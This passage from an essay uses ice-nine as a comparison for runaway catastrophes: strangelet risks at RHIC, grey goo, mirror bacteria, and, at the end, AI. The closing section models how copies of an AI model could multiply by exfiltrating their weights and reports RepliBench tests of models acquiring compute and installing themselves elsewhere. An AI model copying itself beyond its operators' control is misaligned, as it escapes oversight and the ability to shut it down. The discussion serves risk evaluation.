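What happens next depends on the strangelet's electric charge. A negative strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. The enlarged strangelet would be positive for a while, but if its most stable charge was negative, it would capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. Dar and colleagues calculated that at about 0.3 billionths of a gram it would be too heavy for solid matter to support and would sink to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram it would be bigger than an atom and could perhaps keep growing whatever its charge.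 If nothing stopped it, the planet would end as a ball about 100 metres in radius. A small positive strangelet would repel other nuclei, gather a cloud of electrons and stay in the laboratory wall like an unusual atom.

The panel did not dispute this account of the growth. It listed ways the process might stop early, but admitted that it knew too little to rely on any of them. So ice-nine was a fair comparison for what a dangerous strangelet might do once it existed, but whether one could exist and whether RHIC could make it depended on how quarks behave.

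### Four conditions

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, replaced the ice-nine comparison with four conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to be a hazard. The panel had a reason to doubt each one.

1. Strange matter must be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Vigorous searches had found no sign of stable strange matter anywhere, and in model calculations it was stable only if one key quantity was lower than physicists usually assumed.
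2. Very small strangelets must last long enough to come to rest in matter, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second. But a small lump has a lot of surface for its size, and surface costs energy, as it does in a tiny ice crystal.
3. The stable form must have a negative charge. An up quark has a charge of +2/3 and the other two kinds −1/3 each, so equal numbers of all three cancel out. Strange quarks are heavier and should be a little scarcer, which leaves the lump positive.
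4. A collision must be able to produce such a strangelet. Strangelets are cold and dense, and the collisions are extremely hot. The panel likened the task to making an ice cube in a furnace.

For the last condition the panel had numbers. Experiments at an older Brookhaven accelerator had measured how often the debris of a collision sticks together to form light nuclei. Nearly every collision makes a nucleus of two particles. Each further proton or neutron cuts the yield to about a fiftieth, and the panel took each strange quark to cut it to about a fifth. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons with a charge of −1 needs 18 further particles and 22 strange quarks, so its yield per collision is roughly:

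(1/50)¹⁸ × (1/5)²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which makes the chance of producing one such strangelet about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The panel thought this estimate was too high because it assumes the clump always turns into strange matter. Most models also predicted that strangelets would be rarer at higher energies, which would have made older accelerators more dangerous than RHIC.

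The four conditions are not independent. Negative strange matter requires strong forces between its quarks, but those same forces tend to push strange matter apart. The third condition therefore makes the first harder to meet, which helps the panel's case. But all four judgments draw on approximate calculations in one theory, so a single mistake could undermine several of them at once. Later work strengthened the theoretical case. Wong reports a study by the Danish physicist Jes Madsen, who found that light strangelets are extremely unstable, heavy ones are hard to make in a collision, and those in between must be positive.

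### What the Moon can tell us

The panel also looked for natural equivalents of the experiment, as Susskind did with ice-nine and the oceans. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, which strike the Moon directly because it has no atmosphere. Fast iron nuclei hit iron in the lunar soil about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second. The Moon has survived roughly 10²⁸ of these collisions in five billion years, 50 million billion times the number planned at RHIC.

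But most of those collisions are much less energetic than RHIC's, and they involve iron, not gold. A strangelet made on the Moon would also usually be moving fast, and might break up before it came to rest. On the least favourable version of its preferred model, the panel reckoned that this made each lunar collision about a million times less informative than one at RHIC. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* works out what remains (here "gold" covers all very heavy nuclei):

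| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon | After allowing for break-up | Upper limit on the chance of disaster in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | no useful limit |

Each limit is RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions divided by the number in the third column. The panel put most weight on the top row because it believed that lower energies favour strangelets and that iron is heavy enough. Both beliefs are reasonable but theoretical. Without them, only the bottom row applies, and there the Moon provides no useful limit.

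### Supernovae, and a way around them

Dar and colleagues found that the Moon's survival is not evidence of safety in any row of the table if strangelets form only in the middle of a collision. RHIC's two beams have equal energy and meet head-on, so a strangelet formed there would be almost at rest in the laboratory. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so the strangelet would fly off at close to the speed of light and almost certainly shatter. The Moon could therefore have survived any number of collisions that would be fatal at Brookhaven. The three physicists thought that strangelets forming only in this way was contrary to what theory predicts, but they wanted a limit that would hold even then.

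They turned to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, some of them nearly head-on, like the beams at RHIC. A slow strangelet made in such a collision would drift until a new star swept it up, and would then convert the star in an explosion like a supernova. They estimated that if each gold collision has a probability p of making a slow strangelet, the average star would contain about 10¹⁶p of them. A galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, contaminated over ten billion years, would then have about 2.5 × 10¹⁶p such explosions a year. Astronomers observe fewer than about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. If strangelets caused up to half of these, p could be at most 10⁻¹⁹.

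RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which puts the yearly risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. On their most pessimistic assumption, that a star takes a hundred times longer to convert than the Earth does, the figure drops to five million years.

All three worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Rivalry doesn't explain their verdict, because CERN might have gained from a delay at Brookhaven. But CERN also planned similar experiments of its own.

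The panel then explained that the supernova limit could fail if strangelets decayed after more than a ten-millionth of a second but long before a star could form. One made in space would vanish harmlessly, but one made at RHIC could stop in the surrounding material and begin to grow. The Moon argument would still hold, because a strangelet that came to rest in lunar soil would have just as much time to react. To escape both limits, strangelets would have to decay in that interval and also form only at the centre of collisions. Jaffe and colleagues regarded that combination as contrived and noted that it would make strangelets no easier to produce. They conceded, however, that observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory limit.

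The Moon limits may also fail under a less contrived assumption. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Adrian Kent (2000), a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, played devil's advocate and noted that these limits disappear if only collisions of gold with gold make strangelets, since lunar soil contains so little gold. He also questioned whether a slow strangelet in space would be as sturdy as an ordinary nucleus, which the supernova limit assumes. Any such limit needs some theory to connect astronomical observations with laboratory collisions, so it is no more reliable than that theory. Kent recommended having one team make the case for safety and another try to refute it, a method he understood analysts of large disasters often use.

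### How small a risk is small enough

"Safe for 500 million years" misdescribes the result, because a yearly risk at the limit, 2 × 10⁻⁹, adds up to one expected catastrophe over that period. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed this out and restated the limit in deaths. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the chance of disaster could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The panel's weakest numerical limit, 10⁻⁵, allows 60,000. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public.

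Álvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the supernova limit, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent's argument is stronger. Expected loss is a standard measure of risk, and most people would consider a small chance of losing everyone at least as bad as the certain loss of the equivalent number of people. But 120 is the largest expected loss that the evidence permits, not a forecast, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. He was judging only whether the astronomical evidence was enough on its own.

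The panel changed its report in response. The first version had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent attributed this to confusion, since nobody would knowingly say that about the destruction of the Earth. The revised version dropped such phrases, did not say what risk was acceptable, and based its case for safety on theory. Kent accepted this as a scientific response but not as a public one. As he understood it, the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the original report, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in 2003.

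Kent also tried to work out how small a risk would be acceptable. British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of certain accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to six billion people gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers it to 10⁻²². Some people involved at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a much looser standard, the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that one danger doesn't justify adding another, avoidable one. Even if the acceptable risk is a thousand times higher than his figure of 10⁻¹⁵, the supernova limit and the more cautious Moon limits are far too weak to show that RHIC meets it. The best Moon limit, about 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, comes close, but it relies on the panel's beliefs about which collisions make strangelets. Either way, the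 safety case for RHIC depends on theoretical arguments.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

How much can a theoretical argument carry? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

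P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A careful reader might allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a thousand times the report's own estimate.

Flaws of this kind are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals. The supernova limit takes about 30 steps to derive, and if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the derivation would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. At Castle Bravo, the physicists had the right theory but an incomplete model. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*,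 advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used to rule out black holes at Brookhaven.

Unknown errors could as easily lower a risk of 50 percent as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so is harmless, because without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. If there is a 90 percent chance that it is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

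The weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument doesn't create a danger, and if this probability were one in a trillion, the correction would be negligible. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest number to estimate, but they want an argument from anyone who sets it very low. RHIC has one, because if somebody found an error in the supernova calculation, there would still be reasons to expect strangelets to be positively charged and difficult to form at the high temperatures of a collision. Several separate arguments give more assurance than a single argument that produces a tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on collider risks. With a figure that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from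 the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

### Survival as biased evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different gap. The Earth's survival for four and a half billion years does not show that planet-destroying events are rare. Even if such events were frequent, any observer would find that their own planet had been spared, because nobody lives on a destroyed one.

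This bias matters most for another scenario the panel considered, in which a collision changes empty space into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light. We could never see that happen elsewhere, because the change would reach us at the same moment as its light. The panel had argued that our existence showed it hadn't happened, an inference Tegmark and Bostrom reject.

Unlike the decay of empty space, strangelets would have effects on other bodies that we could observe. Telescopes still show Mercury and Neptune as normal planets, so they have not collapsed into balls of strange matter. Their survival is good evidence of safety unless a converted planet would have thrown out strangelets that destroyed us too. Planets around other stars, and stars more than ten billion years old, make that exception less worrying. Ord and colleagues write that RHIC had run for five years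 on a flawed safety report before anyone noticed this gap. The criticism is fair for the decay of empty space, but much less so for strangelets, where the panel had relied on evidence from the Moon and the stars.

Tegmark and Bostrom also argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours, and they derived a new limit of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this doesn't follow, because a strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If the rate of destruction is constant, a planet that formed late is as likely to last long enough for observers to appear as one that formed early, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's age. His objection is weaker against the decay of empty space, which would ruin a region whether or not it held planets yet.

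The same bias limits what we can infer from RHIC's safe operation, since a fatal run would have left nobody to record it. Even without that problem, the record would be weak evidence. Five safe years would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk above 45 percent, and 25 safe years only one above 11 percent. Both limits are far too high to help settle a dispute over a risk of 10⁻⁸. RHIC's measurements are more useful than its safety record because they can show whether light nuclei become rarer at high energy, as the panel's models predicted.

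### An earlier scare without ice-nine

Ice-nine helped the public picture the question, but the answer came entirely from quark charges, lunar soil and counts of supernovae. Physicists also didn't need the novel to think of the question, since some of them had asked a very similar one in the 1970s.

*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes the startup of the Bevalac, an accelerator for heavy nuclei at Berkeley, where Kapusta was then a graduate student. Two theorists had recently suggested that nuclear matter might have a much denser form, possibly more stable than the ordinary one. A few physicists worked out that a lump of it might sink into the Earth and consume the planet within seconds. Hardly anyone took this seriously, but a committee met behind closed doors to decide whether the experiments should go ahead.

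Its one-page report was dated May 1979, about five years after the first experiments with light nuclei and two before those with uranium. The report never circulated widely, so outsiders had little chance to check it for mistakes, as Kent did with Brookhaven's. When Kapusta later asked the Berkeley laboratory for the report, the director's office found no record of it. The Brookhaven review was public because the alarm had been public, though nobody can say how much of that alarm was due to "ice-9" and how much to black holes and a headline in the Sunday Times.

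## Grey goo and mirror bacteria: two warnings about self-copying agents

Grey goo and mirror bacteria would spread by building copies of themselves from raw materials, as living cells do, whereas ice-nine and strangelets would spread by converting whatever they touched. Grey goo is the popular name for hypothetical tiny machines that would consume the biosphere. The engineer Eric Drexler described this danger in 1986 and later regretted using the name. Mirror bacteria don't exist either, but some of the biologists who once hoped to build them now say that nobody should.

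### Drexler's doubling sum

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed molecular machines called assemblers, which would build things a few atoms at a time. An assembler that could build another assembler would be a replicator. Fear of self-copying machines is older than Drexler's book. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the subject, lists writers who voiced it in every decade from the 1910s on. Drexler added an estimate of how fast such a machine might work.

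In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he allowed a billion atoms for the whole machine, including a simple computer, and supposed that it could handle a million atoms a second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions. He imagined one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, and the number of replicators doubles in each:

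2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

These 68.7 billion machines would barely be visible. A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, so the whole population would weigh 1.4 milligrams. The numbers become frightening if the doubling continues. After 66 doublings, or about 18 hours, the replicators would weigh more than a tonne, and after 138 doublings, or 38 hours, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler pointed out that the bottle would run dry long before that.

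The same calculation works for bacteria. A single *E. coli* cell that divided every 20 minutes would have descendants heavier than the Earth in about 44 hours. But real bacteria run out of food, and other organisms eat them. The calculation gives only how quickly a population could grow without limits, so the case for grey goo depends on what would limit the replicators.

Drexler thought that natural competitors might not stop self-copying machines. He warned that artificial "plants" could crowd out real ones with inedible foliage, a warning *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also records, and that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. But a replicator in the wild would have no supply of prepared chemicals. It would have to find the right elements, break them out of wood or flesh, get the energy for this from its food or sunlight, and get rid of heat.

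### Freitas's limits

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, quantified these obstacles in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He assumed that converting a kilogram of living matter would take about 100 megajoules, all of which ends up as heat. He calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need some 20 months to finish. Faster ones would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner.

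A rough calculation supports him. The dry matter in all living things weighs about 10¹⁵ kg, so converting it would release about 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months and the Earth's surface, that is nearly 4 watts per square metre, about the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

At Drexler's pace, one replicator's descendants would reach 10¹⁵ kg in about 29 hours, and half of the conversion would happen in the last 1,000 seconds. In that time they would give off about 100,000 watts per square metre, about 400 times what the Earth absorbs from sunlight. They also couldn't reach their food in time, because a steady wind of 10 metres per second would take 23 days to carry a replicator halfway around the world.

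Freitas's limits rule out a catastrophe overnight but not one that takes a year or two. His estimate of 20 months also depends on his figure for energy. A design that needed only 10 megajoules per kilogram could finish in two months with the same warming. Early detection helps only if someone is watching and has a way to respond, which is why Freitas recommended infrared surveillance from satellites and a moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) had several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had often lacked them.

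### Joy's essay and Crichton's novel

Most people who heard of grey goo never saw the numbers. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology share a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because one replicator can become many, and a small group with the right knowledge might make the first. He discussed Drexler's grey goo at length, and in a note he compared it to ice-nine.

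Joy proposed to "relinquish" the most dangerous lines of research. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, writes that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had been discussing for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until its safety issues were settled. The proposed moratorium was far broader than the danger warranted, since most nanotechnologists were working on materials, coatings and electronics that cannot copy themselves.

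In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, a company loses control of a swarm of microscopic flying robots in the Nevada desert, and the swarm reproduces, evolves and hunts people. University of Toronto Magazine describes the book as built on Drexler's idea, but Crichton changed the mechanism. Drexler's replicators are dangerous because they eat and multiply without any plan, whereas Crichton's swarm learns, partly because its software imitates predators. In a review that *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* cites as skeptical, the physicist Freeman Dyson objected that air resistance would make such tiny machines far too slow to chase anyone. His objection rules out the chase scenes, but it doesn't apply to a replicator that drifts on the wind like pollen.

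### The official answer, and Drexler's

In 2003 British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales feared grey goo, a phrase he later said he had never used. That summer the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It gave much more attention to manufactured nanoparticles, which might be harmful to inhale, and advised laboratories and factories to treat them as hazardous until more was known. According to *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis, the need to investigate nanoparticles was the only nanotechnology policy issue on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming.

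Drexler himself had answered this fear a month earlier in "Safe exponential manufacturing", where he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful nanotechnology doesn't need free-living replicators. They proposed factories in which molecular machines stay fixed in place and receive power, instructions and purified materials from outside. One factory could still make the parts for another, so output could grow exponentially, but the machines could not move about, live off natural materials or mutate.

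The press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) acknowledged that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. Phoenix and Drexler argued that building one would be difficult and would gain its maker little. They still wanted governments to prohibit such machines, but they worried more about weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If they were right, grey goo could hardly arise unless someone made it on purpose.

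Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that the fear had hampered rational debate and distracted from serious issues such as research paths and strategic competition.

It is hard to say how much the fear harmed nanotechnology. American federal spending on the field roughly doubled between 2001 and 2004, so the field as a whole was not starved of money. Drexler's own area, molecular manufacturing, fared worse. In a published exchange with him in 2003, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". But Smalley also argued that assemblers were chemically impossible, which would have been reason enough not to fund them. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organization, that "nanotechnology" often referred to work in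 materials and small devices that was substantially unrelated to molecular manufacturing. The fear may have helped marginalize his ideas, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the scientific doubts.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. This handedness, called chirality, matters because molecules in a cell recognize each other by shape. As the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala explains in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, "My left glove won't fit my right hand".

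A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution can't produce one from existing life because it works in small steps, and a cell with only some of its parts reversed wouldn't function. People might be able to build one, though. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA, and other researchers are trying to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. If those researchers succeed, someone could in principle follow the same procedure with mirror-image parts.

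According to MIT Technology Review's feature *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, chemists at Purdue University briefly raised the danger after another team reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992. They noted that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life if they escaped from a laboratory. A thorough analysis came only in December 2024, when *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared as a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Most of the 38 scientists behind the warning had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major risk.

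### The steps of the warning

The scientists first argue that mirror bacteria could grow. Reversing every molecule in a bacterium does not change how those molecules react with one another, so a mirror bacterium would behave exactly like the ordinary one it was copied from in surroundings where nothing else is chiral. Many bacteria, including *E. coli*, grow well in the laboratory on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions would too. Such nutrients also exist in nature and inside animals. This is the firmest step in the argument because it combines a well-understood symmetry with experiments on living bacteria.

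Bacteria regularly enter healthy animals through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Much of that system works by recognizing chiral molecules. Experiments show that immune cells have trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments they use to identify an invader, and that such proteins don't reliably provoke antibodies. Adamala and colleagues infer that a whole mirror bacterium might multiply unchecked inside people and many other species, and could kill them. But the experiments used isolated proteins, and nobody has tested the immune system against a mirror cell. The immune defences of plants and invertebrates are also less well studied.

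Finally, a mirror bacterium would have to survive outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, because its mirror-image machinery couldn't read their genes. Other microbes might fail to digest it, and most natural antibiotics might not work on it. But as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges, it would also find less to eat, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness.

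Slow growth doesn't make an organism harmless. What matters is whether it multiplies faster than it dies. If r is the growth rate and d the death rate, a population that starts at N₀ has this size after time t:

N = N₀e^((r − d)t)

Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond grow at 0.5 per day and die at the same rate, so their number stays constant. Mirror bacteria that grew at only 0.1 per day but died at 0.05 would double in number about every two weeks. If they grew at 0.04 instead, they would die out. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Much of the ecological argument depends on whether mirror bacteria would grow faster than they die, and in how many places.

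Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that safeguards would be enough. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and someone else could remove the safeguard deliberately. Mirror viruses might reduce an outbreak, but according to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, there is "little realistic prospect" that they would avert the harm.

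### Objections

The most common objection is that the evidence is thin. According to IFLScience, Michael Kay, one of the 38, said there wasn't enough information to estimate the risk definitively. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the strongest collection of doubts, from a September 2025 workshop in Washington. One speaker said significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing. Others asked whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments and whether predators would leave them alone.

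Some immune defences don't depend on handedness. The biomedical engineer Neha Kamat's slides in *Mirror Image Biology* (Kamat, 2025) list several that should still work against mirror life, though perhaps more slowly. One is reactive oxygen, which damages molecules of either handedness. Antibodies might also work, since at least one study suggests that some prefer right-handed amino acids. But according to another National Academies presentation, nobody has done the experiments to show whether the body can make antibodies against a mirror cell's surface. These defences weaken the warning about mirror bacteria but don't refute it, because a slower response could still come too late.

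Reversed molecules might also make a bacterium worse at causing disease. British government advisers raised this possibility, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. Many germs use proteins that fit their host's proteins, and a mirror protein wouldn't fit. Adamala and colleagues reply that a bacterium might not need such proteins if it could enter through ordinary wounds and meet no resistance. Their answer is plausible, but it makes the argument depend more on how badly the immune system would fail.

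Earlier alarms about biotechnology also give some reason to be cautious about such warnings. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, reminded the workshop that a 2016 American threat assessment had listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction. Later assessments downgraded it to a technology to watch, then stopped mentioning it. But those fears were about how people might use a tool, whereas mirror bacteria could spread regardless of what their makers intended.

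The objection about timing is weaker. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that scientists could create mirror microbes in 10 to 30 years for about half a billion dollars. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives the same time range. A long delay means nobody needs to panic, but it also gives governments time to agree on rules before any laboratory has much to lose from them.

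### What scientists and officials decided

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders not support attempts. They also wanted to prevent the production of complete mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins. They proposed no new restrictions on smaller mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs, and wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue. These restrictions are much narrower than the moratorium the ETC Group had demanded for nanotechnology.

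Scientists discussed the proposal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of 11 people who co-wrote the *Science* article, requested the Washington workshop, but the proceedings cover the doubters' views at length. The National Academies didn't endorse any speaker's view or seek a consensus.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further, calling, at least in a draft, for a precautionary international moratorium on creating mirror cells, Charo told the workshop. She said that nothing existed to enforce it and warned that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a disguised ban. Adamala and colleagues name a condition, compelling evidence of safety, but don't specify which experiments would meet it.

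In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that self-replicating mirror cells could in some scenarios be catastrophic, according to kz24.news. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advised the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, because working only with allies could provoke the competition that everyone needs to avoid. It also rejected secrecy as infeasible and destabilizing. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title's verdict, but finds that prevention is proving harder than one might expect.

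### How the two warnings compare

Both warnings describe something that would copy itself, escape and face no natural enemies, and Drexler's artificial "bacteria" sound a good deal like mirror bacteria. But mirror bacteria would be changed versions of organisms that already copy themselves, evolve and kill people, while Drexler's replicators would be a new kind of machine, and chemists disputed whether anyone could build them.

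The two dangers would also arise differently. Phoenix and Drexler could argue that ordinary progress in nanotechnology wouldn't produce a free-living replicator, because industry would never need one. In mirror biology, however, researchers have good reasons to make longer mirror molecules and better synthetic cells, and each success makes mirror bacteria a little easier to create, even if nobody wants them. Governments therefore have more reason to act early on mirror bacteria.

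People often point to the scientists' willingness to give up their own work. Some of the 38 had long-term goals of creating mirror bacteria, and Adamala and Glass, who wrote *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, build synthetic cells themselves but think this one isn't worth the risk. Their change of mind counters the suspicion that they exaggerate to attract money for the project. It is good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right. The sacrifice was limited, since the goal was at least a decade away and most of their research can continue. Drexler also wanted to prohibit the dangerous version of his own idea.

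The newer warning's greatest advantage is that scientists can check much of it without building the organism. They can examine the conditions for disaster one at a time, as the Brookhaven panel did with strangelets. Participants in the Washington workshop suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals or lab-grown tissue to see how quickly the immune system reacts. Researchers could also offer mirror proteins to microbes that eat bacteria. The results could raise or lower the estimated risk, although no collection of parts will behave exactly like a living cell.

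The workshop also discussed where research should stop. The biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, might be a red line because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Other participants thought significant technical hurdles might remain even after that. They can debate where to draw the line because the intermediate steps are known. Drexler's readers in 1986 had no comparable list of steps between existing chemistry and grey goo.

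## What ice-nine does and does not tell us about AI

Few people who write about AI use ice-nine. Michael Nielsen seems to be the only well-known writer who discusses it at any length, and even he doesn't say that AI resembles the crystal. In his November 2023 talk, he mentions it alongside easily made black holes and antimatter bombs, and admits that such examples are sometimes fanciful. Two months earlier, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) had given ice-nine several paragraphs, but he first asked readers to forget about AI entirely and consider whether a cheap and simple way to destroy the world could exist at all.

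*AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (Gray, 2026) opens instead with *Roadside Picnic*, a Soviet novel in which people scavenge the strange objects that aliens left behind after a brief stop on Earth. The novel suits Gray's complaint that AI systems are passing the point where humans can understand or control them.

A reader of *Cat's Cradle* could compare AI with ice-nine itself, with the knowledge of how to make it, or with a dangerous possession passed from owner to owner. Under Hesse and Bartha's test, each comparison holds only if whatever causes the disaster in the novel also operates in the case of AI.

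### AI as the crystal

Ice-nine freezes the sea because each crystal makes more crystal, the water it needs is all around it, and nothing removes it. An AI system could share the first feature. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in a file. If a system managed to copy its weights to another computer and run them there, it would have made a second system able to do the same.

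But a copy of a large model can't run just anywhere. *The open weight paradox*, an online essay, says the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, more than ten of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold. Compressed to one byte each, they fit on a server with eight of those chips, which together draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. Whoever owns the chips pays for the electricity and can switch them off. Smaller models run on a laptop, but they can do less.

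A simple model shows how much depends on removal. Suppose that each copy running at the start of a week leaves an average of R copies at the end of it, counting itself if it survives. After t weeks, N₀ copies have become:

N = N₀ × Rᵗ

With R = 1.5, 100 copies become about 5,770 after ten weeks, while with R = 0.8 only about 11 are left. Fairly ordinary security measures could lower R that much. If each copy has a 70 percent chance of surviving the week and makes two attempts to start another, each with a 40 percent chance of success, R is 0.7 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.5. If defenders cut the chance of survival to 40 percent and the success rate to 20 percent, R is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Ice-nine in the novel never faces such losses, so we can't infer R for an AI system from its spread.

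As the copies multiplied, they would also attract attention. If each copy needed a server with eight H100s, 5,770 copies would use about 46,000 chips and draw about 32 megawatts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured some of the abilities that would affect R. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, 20 families of tasks in which a model has to acquire money and computing power, copy out model weights, install itself on new machines and keep running there. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families when given ten attempts at each task. It could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but it struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent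 in 2025.

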